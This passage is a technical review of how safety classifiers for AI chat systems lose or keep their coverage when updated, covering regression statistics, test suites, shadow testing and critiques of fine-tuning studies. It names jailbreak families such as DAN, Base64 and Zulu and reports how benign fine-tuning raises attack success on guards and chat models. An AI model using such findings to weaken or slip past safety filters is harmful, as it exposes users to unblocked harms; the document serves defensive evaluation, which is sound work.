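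### Negative flips

A guard can keep the same recall in a cell while catching different messages. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced a measure for such changes in image classifiers. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of negative flips among all test items:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[old answer correct and new answer wrong]

The bracket counts as 1 when both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on 100 items.

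| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 87 | 3 |
| Old version wrong | 5 | 5 |

The update fixed five errors and introduced three, so the negative flip rate (NFR) is 3%. Judging both versions by the current labels prevents a learned policy change from counting as a negative flip. The old version is wrong on every item whose label the new policy reversed, so learning the new rule counts as a positive flip.

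The same three items give different figures when the denominator changes. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 3/90, or 3.3%. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, divide by the new model's errors, which gives 3/8, so more than a third of the remaining errors would not have occurred without the update. Yan and colleagues also use a relative rate, which divides the NFR by the NFR one would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated. That expected NFR is the old accuracy times the new error rate, here 0.90 × 0.08, or 7.2%.

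These figures don't show which cells contain the flips. If self-harm makes up 10% of the test and all three negative flips fall there, self-harm accuracy could drop by 30 points while the overall NFR stays at 3%. A guard team should compute the rate for every cell, separately for harmful and harmless items, because a negative flip means a missed harm in the first group and a new false alarm in the second.

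Some flipping is normal. Yan and colleagues trained the same image network twice from different starting weights. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. About 5.2% of the images were right in the first copy and wrong in the second, which is the negative flip rate (NFR). Xie and colleagues extended the measure to text with BERT, an early language model widely used for classification. When they changed only the random seed, the average NFR was between 2.3% and 4.2% on four tasks. On one of these tasks, replacing BERT with its larger version raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but the NFR was 2.8%, eight times the gain. *MUSCLE* (2024) found the same problem in updates of generative language models, with more negative flips where the overall gain was smaller.

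A nonzero NFR is thus weak evidence of forgetting. The evidence is stronger if the NFR is clearly higher than it would be after changing only the random seed, or if the flips cluster in one category.

Counting flips also misses changes that don't cross the threshold. A self-harm message whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.55 is still blocked at a threshold of 0.5, but a slightly different wording may get through. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how much a single run misses by asking two versions of Llama 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose by a net 1.6 points, with answers reliably improving on 11.0% of the questions and reliably getting worse on 10.3%. A single run without random sampling showed no change on 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the questions it marked as changed had not reliably changed. If a guard returns a score, the team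 can more easily detect these changes by comparing scores directly instead of running each message ten times.

### Backward transfer over several updates

Organizations often update a guard more than once, and small losses can add up. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on every task after each round of training. They write R with two indices, so that R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. After T tasks, backward transfer is

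BWT = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over the tasks i = 1 to T − 1

Backward transfer measures how much later training has changed the score on each earlier task since the model learned that task. A positive value means later training helped, and a large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. With a single update, backward transfer is the new score on the old test minus the old score.

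Suppose a guard scores 0.90 on its original test. Its score on that test rises to 0.93 after an update on loan scams, then falls to 0.85 after a later update on drug rules. On the loan-scam test, it scores 0.88 right after the loan-scam update and 0.86 after the drug-rules update. Backward transfer is the average of the two changes, 0.85 − 0.90 and 0.86 − 0.88, which is −0.035.

This calculation leaves out the temporary rise to 0.93. The average forgetting measure in *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the best earlier score instead, and averages 0.08 and 0.02 to get 0.05. This comparison is often more useful for a guard, because users have already had the better version's protection.

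Backward transfer depends on the amount of training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 sets of rotated handwritten digits in sequence, and backward transfer was −0.08 after one pass through each set and −0.40 after five. Backward transfer also averages over tasks, and each task score may itself average over categories, so it can hide a lost category just as mean recall does, and the full table of scores is more informative.

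### How many lost items count as evidence

After counting the losses and gains in a cell, the team has to check whether chance could explain them. McNemar's test suits this comparison because it uses the same items for both versions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. If the update made no difference overall, each remaining item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact binomial version of the test when fewer than 25 items remain, which will usually be the case in a single cell.

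A cell with five losses and one gain is quite consistent with chance. If losses and gains are equally likely, the six changes are like six coin tosses, which have 64 equally likely outcomes. Seven of those contain at most one gain. Doubling to include equally extreme results in the other direction gives p = 2 × 7/64, or about 0.22. Five losses and no gains give about 0.06, and it takes six losses without a gain to get below the usual limit of 0.05.

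A test on a small cell can miss a large regression. If recall in a cell of 30 items falls by 20 points, with seven losses and one gain, the p-value is 0.07. The same fall in a cell of 100 items, with 23 losses and three gains, gives a p-value below 0.0001.

*Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026) used the exact test to compare Borealis 2, a localized model further trained from Google's Gemma 4, with Gemma 4 itself on questions about figures in Norwegian law. On the main measure, the two differed by only 0.2 percentage points (one-sided p = 0.67). A secondary measure counted answers that gave a value from after the date in the question. Gemma alone made this error on 31 questions and Borealis alone on four (p < 0.0001).

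Agreement between two models can mislead. Another pair in the study did not differ on any of the 411 main questions, but both were repeating themselves heavily, and one gave only 41 distinct answers to all 916 questions. Two guards that miss every self-harm message would also agree perfectly, so a paired test should include recall figures.

A test can show zero losses even when an update has broken some cases. If the update breaks 3% of the cases of some kind, a random sample of 100 cases of that kind will contain no broken ones about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048). So after zero losses in 100 cases, the team can be 95% confident only that the true loss rate is below about 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases.

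#### Non-inferiority margins

A p-value above 0.05 often means only that the test was too small to detect a loss. For a release decision, it makes more sense to require evidence that the new version is not much worse. Before testing, the team sets the largest loss it would accept, called the non-inferiority margin, and it approves the update only if a confidence interval for the loss rules out anything larger.

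Suppose the margin for self-harm is three points of recall. In a cell of 400 harmful items, the update misses 12 that the old classifier caught and catches eight that it missed, a net loss of one point. The one-sided 95% limit, using a normal approximation, is a loss of about 2.8 points, which is within the margin, so the update passes. In a cell of 100 items, three losses and two gains also give a net loss of one point, but the limit is about 4.7 points, so the update fails. A small test therefore delays a release under this rule, whereas it would make a bad update more likely to pass a plain significance test.

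The team has to choose the margin, which is the largest loss it will accept in each category, because statistics can't determine it. A team might accept a five-point loss on profanity but only one point on child safety, and it should write these numbers down before it sees the results.

#### Testing many cells at once

With 30 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 79%. A common remedy is Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and applies stricter limits to the smallest ones. With 30 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. The exact test reaches that limit with 11 losses and no gains, instead of the six losses needed at the 5% level.

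Holm's correction reduces false alarms but makes real losses harder to detect, which is a serious drawback in a safety check. It is appropriate for claiming that an update damaged a particular category, but less suitable for deciding whether to release. If the team requires every cell to pass its non-inferiority test, it needs no correction, because an update with an unacceptable loss in one cell still has at most a 5% chance of passing that cell's test. However, some harmless updates will fail in at least one cell and need more test items.

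### Functional test suites

A functional test checks one specific ability with short, purpose-written cases. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests for English hate speech, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, such as slurs, threats and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover harmless contrasts, such as quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. After five annotators checked each case, 3,728 remained.

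The suite revealed weaknesses that didn't show in ordinary scores. Two BERT classifiers with a macro F1 of about 70 on their own test data got 12% to 13% right on negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". One caught 35% of the cases that named women, but 69% to 74% when the same sentences named any of six other groups. A guard team can run a suite like this on the old and new versions of its classifier and compare the scores test by test.

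Versions for other languages followed. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) covered ten languages with 36,582 cases. In that paper, a classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data reached a macro F1 of 84.7 on ordinary Spanish test data but only 69.5 on the Spanish functional tests. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) added Singlish, Malay, Tamil and Singapore's Mandarin.

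Ng and colleagues also compared models tuned on English data alone with models tuned on English, Mandarin and Malay. Adding Mandarin and Malay raised average accuracy on hateful cases from 11% to 41%, but lowered it on harmless cases from 98% to 78%. Part of the gain may therefore come from flagging more text of both kinds, which a test on hateful cases alone would not have shown. Accuracy on hateful cases in Tamil, which was in neither training set, rose only from 1% to 6%.

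Translating test cases can introduce errors. For the multilingual suite, native-speaking experts adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. The Singapore team had bilingual translators correct machine translations, and dropped some templates with no local equivalent. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) had translators edit machine translations in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers still judged about 5% of 16,415 cases to be nonsense, because of translation errors or cultural mismatches. Flips on such cases don't show whether the classifier got better or worse. Translated cases also miss euphemisms and slurs that have no English original, so the retention set should label which cases are translations, and their results should be reported separately from those for native cases.

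A large number of cases can give false confidence, because most cases in these suites are built from templates and differ only in the name of the group. When Xie and colleagues ran 500 cases for each of several language skills, models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test together. One update turned 90% of the cases in one test into negative flips. Five hundred sentences from a few templates therefore provide far less evidence than 500 independent observations, and McNemar's test would give a p-value that is much too small. Resampling whole templates is a safer way to compute confidence intervals.

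Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a functional test shows only that the classifier lacks that particular weakness. The HateCheck family covers only hate speech, so a team has to write its own tests for self-harm or fraud. The cases do not change as slang changes, and because they are public, they are likely to end up in training data over time. The researchers suggest writing training examples that resemble the failed cases. This may improve the classifier, but the suite is then no longer an independent test of those abilities.

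### Repeating the training run

Fine-tuning involves chance, because a random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two language models on two general-purpose data sets, with five seeds for each combination, and sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Random sampling of the answers caused some of this difference, but the scores varied even without sampling. These models generated answers instead of classifying text, so a safety classifier may vary less.

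*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated the same fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bars for a finite test set suggest. The paper describes this variation as a noise floor. The researchers had previously been reporting differences between recipes that were too small to distinguish from chance.

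Such noise can make the worse method look better when a test uses only one seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defenses against harmful fine-tuning, RepNoise and BECON, using a score where lower is better. In one setting, RepNoise scored 15.7 and BECON 27.5 with the first seed. With the other two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 24.6.

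A team that localizes a guard can run the same training three to five times and compare the cells. If self-harm recall drops every time, the data or the method is probably at fault. If it drops only once, the team can choose another run, but it should test that run on fresh items, because picking the best of several runs inflates its score. Xie and colleagues trained 20 copies of BERT, used half of the test data to find the copy that flipped least against the others, and measured that copy on the other half. Its average NFR was 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for ordinary copies.

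Repeated runs show how reliable the training method is. The single version that the team ships still has to pass the item-by-item comparison itself.

### Comparing both versions on live traffic

A retention set contains only harms that somebody thought of. To find others, a team can run the new version in shadow mode, where it scores real messages but the old version still decides what to block. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) places this step after the offline tests and before a trial in which the new version handles a small share of traffic. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of updates to robot-like agents, 40% of the regression detections came from shadow mode, and isolated tests had missed every regression found that way. Many of those failures depended on live timing, so the figure may be lower for a text classifier.

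Reviewers can't label all the traffic, but they can compare the old and updated versions by labeling only the messages on which the two disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out that a message on which both versions give the same answer contributes nothing to the difference in their error rates, whatever the correct answer is. Suppose the versions disagree on 600 of 100,000 messages, including 450 that only the old version flags. Reviewers read the 450 and find 390 false alarms that the update has fixed and 60 real harms that it now misses. If 40 of the 60 are threats by illegal lenders against borrowers' families, the team has found a type of harm missing from its retention set and can add such cases to the next edition.

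The paper also offers a statistical test that stays valid when a team checks the results continuously and stops once the evidence is sufficient. Ordinary p-values do not allow this, because repeated checking makes a favorable result more likely to occur by chance. For minor updates, such as routine retraining or compressed copies of a model, the method approved 98% of benign updates without any labels. A localized guard will usually disagree with its predecessor more often than these updates do and need more labels.

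Low disagreement between the old and new versions rules out large losses only for common harms. If the versions disagree on 0.6% of traffic, their overall error rates differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. But if self-harm makes up 0.1% of traffic, the new version could miss all of it without pushing disagreement above 0.6%. The team therefore has to examine disagreements by category and language, and run the shadow test long enough to collect rare cases.

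When there are too many disagreements to read, it is safer to read a random sample from each category and language, plus every disagreement in the most severe categories, than to rank disagreements by how likely they are to be regressions. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for such a ranking, including the new model's confidence and the distance between the two models' outputs, and none worked best across all tasks and updates.

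Disagreement sampling cannot find harms that both versions let through. These are not regressions, but they may be the most common failures in a new language. Finding them requires user reports or a separate random sample of messages that both versions labeled safe.

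## Experiments that fine-tune on new data alone

The most direct test of forgetting would be to fine-tune a released guard model on labeled messages in one new language, then retest it in English, category by category. A brief search found no published study that does this. The Polish version of Llama Guard 3 that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained would be a natural candidate for this test.

The closest experiments fine-tune a guard without any old examples and then retest it, but the new data are harmless instructions, disguised attacks, or images labeled under a different policy. A larger study varied the language of the new data, but it tested chat models instead of guards.

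### Harmless instructions and three guards

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. The guards were IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters), Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and WildGuard, an open guard built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The researchers trained compressed copies of the models with LoRA for three passes through the data, or about 188 weight updates.

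They then sent each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched the replies for keywords. Replies that explicitly declined counted as refusals, those with harmful content as compliance, and all others as "ambiguous". The table gives the number of refusals for each guard, including a version trained with a protective penalty.

| Guard | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
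| Granite Guardian | 17 of 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 of 20 | 3 | 5 |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 | 1 | 4 |

Granite Guardian's refusals fell from 85% to 0%, and all 20 of its replies became ambiguous. The paper calls this a complete collapse, but there are several reasons to doubt that the guard simply lost its ability to recognize harm.

Guard models return labels, so scoring them with a keyword search for refusals would count a correct "unsafe" as ambiguous. That would explain why Llama Guard 3, before fine-tuning, refused only one prompt and gave 18 ambiguous replies. By this measure, harmless fine-tuning even improved Llama Guard, raising its refusals from one to three.

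The training data are also a problem, because Alpaca teaches a model to carry out instructions, whereas a team that localizes a guard trains it on messages with safety labels. A guard trained on Alpaca may stop giving verdicts because it has learned a different output format, even if it can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Measuring the probability that the model assigns to its "unsafe" label would have shown whether it had lost the ability to make that distinction or only the output format.

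The Granite run may also have failed for technical reasons. The researchers recorded the guard's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally for each prompt, and compared them before and after training. Four of their six measures came out as exactly zero at the last layer:

- the similarity in direction between each prompt's old and new activations
- the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless prompt
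- the same distance divided by the spread within each group (the Fisher score)
- CKA, which is 1 when two models arrange a set of prompts in the same way.

Hossain and colleagues interpret the zeros as a sign that fine-tuning destroyed the boundary between harmful and harmless text, but ordinary forgetting would rarely produce exact zeros. All four would appear if the model returned a vector of zeros for every prompt, for instance after a numerical error. The other two measures, which describe how far the activations moved, would then reflect only the size of the original activations. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers. Repeating the run with another seed would be an easy check, but the paper reports no repeats.

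The paper explains the collapse with a "specialization hypothesis", which proposes that guards concentrate their knowledge of harm in a few directions of activation space, making them efficient but fragile. As support, it compares Granite's 85-point fall with one of about 55 points in an earlier study of chat models. But Llama Guard and WildGuard are also specialized guards, and Llama Guard's refusals rose by 10 points while WildGuard's fell by 30. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on the Granite run, which may have failed.

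#### WildGuard's attack success rate

A larger test on WildGuard gives better evidence. The researchers took harmful prompts from four public test sets and used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each attack succeeded.

| Version of WildGuard | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.0% | 9.4% | 13.0% | 18.8% | 17.1% |
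| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 5.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 3.6% |

These percentages fit a total of 392 prompts, with 36 successful attacks before fine-tuning and 67 after it. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen. A paired test would give a p-value of about 0.003 even in the least favorable case, where none of the 36 prompts that succeeded before fine-tuning succeeded again after it. But the result comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show how much another seed would change it.

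It is also unclear how closely this rate corresponds to missed harms. Every prompt was harmful, so the researchers could have counted a guard's misses from its labels alone. They used a judge, which suggests that they scored WildGuard's written replies as they would score a chatbot's. Training on Alpaca would make a model more willing to answer, whether or not it also labels prompts less accurately.

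The paper states that the success rate rose in 14 of 22 harm categories, but its table shows a rise in 11, a fall in two and no change in nine. The percentages are consistent with 10 or 16 prompts per category, so a single prompt changes a category's rate by about 10 or 6 percentage points. The largest rise, from 10% to 40% for malware and hacking, amounts to three prompts. No category rose by more than three prompts, and five of the 11 rose by one. Losing three prompts and gaining none gives a p-value of 0.25 in the exact paired test. The data therefore support an overall increase but can't identify which categories WildGuard lost.

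### A penalty on changes in activations

To keep the guard from losing what it already catches, Hossain and colleagues add a term to the training loss that discourages changes in how the guard represents harm. Their three-step method is called Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization.

1. Before training, the original guard processes 80 probe prompts, half of them harmful, and the researchers record its activations at several layers.
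2. At each layer, they compute 32 directions that capture much of the variation among the probes. They amplify the difference between the harmful and harmless averages so that it dominates the calculation.
3. During fine-tuning, the guard and a frozen copy of the original process the probes, and the penalty grows as their activations move apart along the 32 directions.

The total loss is

L_total = L_task + λ × average over probes of Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h_new − h_old)‖²

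where the sum runs over the layers. The two h terms are the new and old activations, U measures the change along the chosen directions, F gives each direction a weight, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Suppose that there are only two directions, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and the activations move by 2 along each. The penalty is (1.5 × 2)² + (0.5 × 2)² = 9 + 1 = 10. The same movement costs nine times as much in the first direction, so training has more freedom to use the second.

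The paper describes the weights as Fisher information, which normally measures how strongly a model's answers depend on a quantity. But the published formula averages the squared activations, so a direction with large activations gets a large weight even if the guard's verdict hardly depends on it.

The penalty strength λ starts at 0.1 and is meant to rise when the task and penalty gradients conflict and fall when they agree. But the method adjusts λ only every 20 updates, and a smoothing rule limits each adjustment to 2.5%. Over 188 updates, λ can only move between about 0.08 and 0.125, so it is close to fixed.

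With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts and its CKA was 0.98. If the plain run failed numerically, this is weak evidence about forgetting, because it compares a working model with a broken one. Llama Guard 3's refusals rose from three to five, but refusal count is a poor measure for that model.

For WildGuard, the penalty lowered the attack success rate to 3.6%, well below the original model's 9.2%. This is surprising for a method that only pulls activations back toward their old positions. The paper argues that the penalty sharpened the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts, and its text reports that the distance between the two groups rose from 37.1 to 62.7. Its main results table, however, shows the distance falling from 11.03 in the original to 8.64 with the penalty and 7.94 after plain fine-tuning. On the 20-prompt test, the penalized WildGuard also refused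 less often than the original.

The paper reports no test on harmless prompts, which would help explain the lower success rate, because a model that declines more requests of every kind would also look safer here. It also doesn't report how well the guards learned the new task. It omits the promised experiments that remove one component at a time, so it is unknown whether the weights and the adaptive strength add anything to a plain penalty.

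The method is also somewhat at odds with the paper's own analysis. The penalty acts directly on the distance activations move, but Hossain and colleagues conclude that this distance is a poor predictor of safety and recommend monitoring CKA and the Fisher score instead. WildGuard's activations moved less than those of the other two guards, yet its refusals still fell from seven to one.

A team trying the idea would need probe prompts for every harm it wants the classifier to keep catching, much as replay needs old examples. The experiment's probes contained 38 distinct harmful prompts, mainly about violence, cybercrime, fraud, drugs and harassment. With the penalty, attacks in the physical-harm category succeeded 10% of the time, up from zero. The paper attributes this to thin coverage in the probes, although the increase is one prompt out of ten.

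### Learning new attacks from unsafe examples

Guards also need updates when users find new ways to disguise a harmful request. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot. In their first test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard flagged 72% of ordinary unsafe prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts after the researchers disguised them with three known attacks.

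AdaptiveGuard, the researchers' own guard, is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. They trained it on 12,233 unsafe and 6,905 safe prompts, all shorter than 100 characters. In use, it compares the internal representation of each new prompt with those of the safe and unsafe training prompts. If the prompt is far from both groups, the guard treats it as unfamiliar and trains on it.

The experiment covered ten attack types: AIM, DAN, Combination, Self Cipher, Deep Inception, Caesar Cipher, Zulu, Base64, SmartGPT and Code Chameleon. For each type, the researchers started from the same original guard, trained it on about 50 attacks, one at a time, and held out 50 others for testing. To measure forgetting, they also tested the guard on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe.

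AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two training prompts, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. The Base64 and Zulu attacks took longer to learn. The researchers then compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. The table gives the range and median over the ten attack types.

| Method | New attacks flagged | F1 on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 90% to 100%, median 100% | 0.848 to 0.856, median 0.852 |
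| Full fine-tuning | 100% for every type | 0.800 to 0.801, median 0.800 |

LoRA learned the attacks almost as well as full fine-tuning did and changed F1 on ordinary prompts by at most 0.4 points during training. Full fine-tuning left F1 on those prompts about five points lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that LoRA preserves old knowledge better, and their results support this. But full fine-tuning may have done more damage than the five-point gap measures.

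A guard that flags all 954 ordinary prompts has a recall of 1 and a precision of 640/954, or 0.67, so its F1 for the unsafe class is 0.803. If it misses four unsafe prompts and still flags every safe one, its F1 is 0.800. Full fine-tuning produced almost exactly this score after all ten attack types, so the fully fine-tuned guard may have lost nearly all ability to recognize harmless prompts.

This is an inference that depends on how the researchers calculated F1. The paper doesn't specify whether the figure covers only the unsafe class or averages both classes. If it averages both equally, flagging everything would score only 0.40, and a score of 0.80 would mean that the guard still worked. The false-positive rate on the 314 safe prompts would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't report that rate for this comparison.

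Every training prompt in the updates was unsafe, so a drift toward flagging everything would be unsurprising. Training only on unsafe prompts is an extreme case of a changed base rate, which pushes all scores up. Full fine-tuning scored 100% on the attack tests, but those tests also contained only unsafe prompts, so they could not reveal this drift.

A guard trained on 50 unsafe Zulu prompts and no harmless ones can score perfectly by flagging everything in Zulu, which would make it useless to a team serving Zulu speakers. The LoRA results do not rule out this shortcut, because none of the ordinary test prompts were in Zulu.

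The automatic trigger for updates carries a related risk because it also selects some ordinary messages. Its precision of 96.8% and recall of 95.5% imply that it marked about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, as unfamiliar. More than half of the prompts in that test were attacks. If attacks made up 1% of 10,000 real messages, the trigger would, at the same rates, select about 96 attacks and 340 ordinary messages. The update experiment used only correctly detected attacks, so it did not test what the guard would learn from ordinary messages selected by mistake. Harmless messages in a new language might well look unfamiliar and be selected too. If the system labeled them all unsafe, it would teach the guard to block that language.

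#### Ten attacks in sequence

In practice, an organization would keep updating one guard instead of starting over for each attack, so Yang and colleagues also trained a single AdaptiveGuard on all ten attack types in turn. It flagged 100% of the held-out attacks of every type. In a second version, training on each type could stop once the guard flagged 95% of the attacks. That guard flagged 98% on average, with 86% for Base64 and 92% for Zulu.

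The paper takes these results as evidence that the guard remembers earlier attacks. But its experiments tested each attack type only right after the guard had learned it, and measuring backward transfer also requires a retest at the end of the sequence. If the guard caught every AIM attack after the first round but only half of them after the tenth, the published table would still show 100% for AIM.

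The sequential test also lacks an F1 score on ordinary prompts. By the end, the guard had trained on nearly 500 unsafe prompts, ten times as many as in each separate run, and no safe ones. If it was drifting toward flagging everything, the effect would be largest here. Retesting it on all ten attacks and the 954 ordinary prompts after the final update would have shown how much it had forgotten about earlier attacks and about ordinary prompts.

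### Training on one policy and testing on five

The AdaptiveGuard updates kept the policy fixed, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changed the policy and kept the test images the same. Its test set, SafeEditBench, pairs images from a public set of unsafe images with copies in which an image editor has replaced the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera.

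Annotators labeled every image under five policies, from the very permissive L1 to the very restrictive L5. All the images are safe under L1, while 59% are unsafe under L5, which forbids even pictures of people kissing. L3 and L4 are closer to common social norms. The model receives the full policy along with each image.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, and trained it on one policy at a time. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, which lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. The table gives accuracy for L1, which has no unsafe images, and F1 for the other policies, all out of 100.

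| Training | Tested on L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL) | 47.46 | 20.59 | 37.36 | 70.87 | 70.34 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50 | 20.59 | 35 | 70.97 | 65.69 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.71 | 14.55 | 41.03 | 73.68 | 58.41 |
| Reinforcement, on L4 | 43.22 | 19.18 | 38.64 | 75.2 | 73.61 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.68 | 19.18 | 40.96 | 73.02 | 84.35 |
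| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.37 | 18.42 | 37.78 | 71.64 | 72.85 |

After supervised training on L1, the guard no longer flagged anything. Every training label was "safe", and the model learned to give that answer under every policy, even though the input spelled out different rules. Including the policy in the input therefore doesn't prevent this failure if the model can fit the training data without using the policy. A team that fine-tunes a guard only on harmless local messages would run the same risk.

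The other supervised runs did much less damage. Training on L4 lowered the score on L5 by 12 points and on L2 by 6, but raised it on L1 by 15 and on L3 by almost 4. Training on L5 raised the L5 score by 14 points and slightly improved L3 and L4. The paper calls the resulting drops on L1 and L2 severe, but the losses in its table are 6.8 points on L1 and 1.4 on L2. The L1 scores are consistent with a test set of 118 images, so the 6.8-point loss amounts to eight images.

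Reinforcement learning usually changed the other scores less than supervised training did. Piao and colleagues present this as better generalization, but the models trained with reinforcement learning also learned less of the policy they trained on. Reinforcement learning on L1 raised the L1 score by 2.5 points, while supervised training raised it by more than 50. On L5, the gains were 2.5 and 14 points. A method that barely changes a model will preserve most of what it could do before, so a fairer comparison would match the methods by how well they learned the new policy.

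Flagging every image under L5 would give an F1 of about 74, which is higher than the scores of the untrained model and all three reinforcement-learning models. Only supervised training on L5 clearly beat that baseline.

#### Gains and losses by harm category

Piao and colleagues also report F1 scores by harm category on UnsafeBench, another image test, using OpenAI's content policy as the prompt. The models include QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard that they treat as a supervised counterpart of their own guard, SafeGuard-VL. They built SafeGuard-VL by training Qwen2.5-VL on captions that describe in detail the harmful content in about 100,000 images, then applying reinforcement learning with safety labels.

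| Category | Qwen2.5-VL | QwenGuard-7B | SafeGuard-VL, captions only | SafeGuard-VL, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 24.5 | 26.3 | 33.8 | 50.6 |
| Violence | 69.1 | 50.0 | 67.0 | 70.5 |
| Self-harm | 55.3 | 59.6 | 45.4 | 55.2 |
| Sexual | 35.5 | 51.2 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Shocking | 47.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Illegal activity | 37.5 | 25.2 | 72.9 | 62.0 |
| Deception | 33.9 | 23.0 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
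| Political | 23.3 | 12.2 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| Spam | 23.0 | 3.7 | 53.1 | 63.3 |
| Overall | 41.7 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 72.2 |

Here the improved average hides losses in individual categories. Training on captions raised the overall score by 25 points but lowered the self-harm score by 10. Reinforcement learning then restored the self-harm score and raised the overall score again, while the illegal activity score fell by 11 points. QwenGuard scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL overall but lower in five of the nine categories, including by 19 points in violence.

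These are F1 scores, so a drop could mean more missed harms, more false alarms or both. The paper also reports no repeated runs. Still, this pattern resembles the localization problem more than the complete collapse after training on L1 does, because most teams would accept an update that raises the overall score by 25 points.

QwenGuard also lost other abilities after specialized training. It scored 84.6 on the test that accompanied its training data, compared with 57.1 for Qwen2.5-VL. On SafeEditBench, however, it scored 32.8 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.7. Its average on four general image-question tests was 36.0, compared with 56.9 for Qwen2.5-VL. When the researchers showed it a street scene, asked how many cars were approaching and told it to reply with a single letter, it returned a safety assessment of the scene. This resembles the Alpaca experiment in reverse, since a model trained only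 to give safety verdicts had stopped following other instructions.

Reinforcement learning on the same training data as QwenGuard left the general average at 57.0. The SafeEditBench score was 45.6, much better than QwenGuard's but three points below the untrained model's. Adding edited image pairs to the training data raised the SafeEditBench score to 49.4. Pairs that differ only in the harmful detail may help because the model can't rely on the rest of the scene.

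### Harmless fine-tuning in nine languages

None of these guard experiments compares the effects of different training languages, but Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did so for chat models in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless prompts and answers in English with the help of a language model and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to train six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on one language at a time, with three seeds each.

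The safety test consisted of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Native speakers checked the translated requests and rewrote them where necessary. The score is the share of requests that the model fulfilled, so a higher number is worse. The table gives results for the smallest model in each family, before and after one pass through the training data.

| Model | Training language | English requests fulfilled | Requests in the training language fulfilled |
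|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same test |
| Gemma 3, 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
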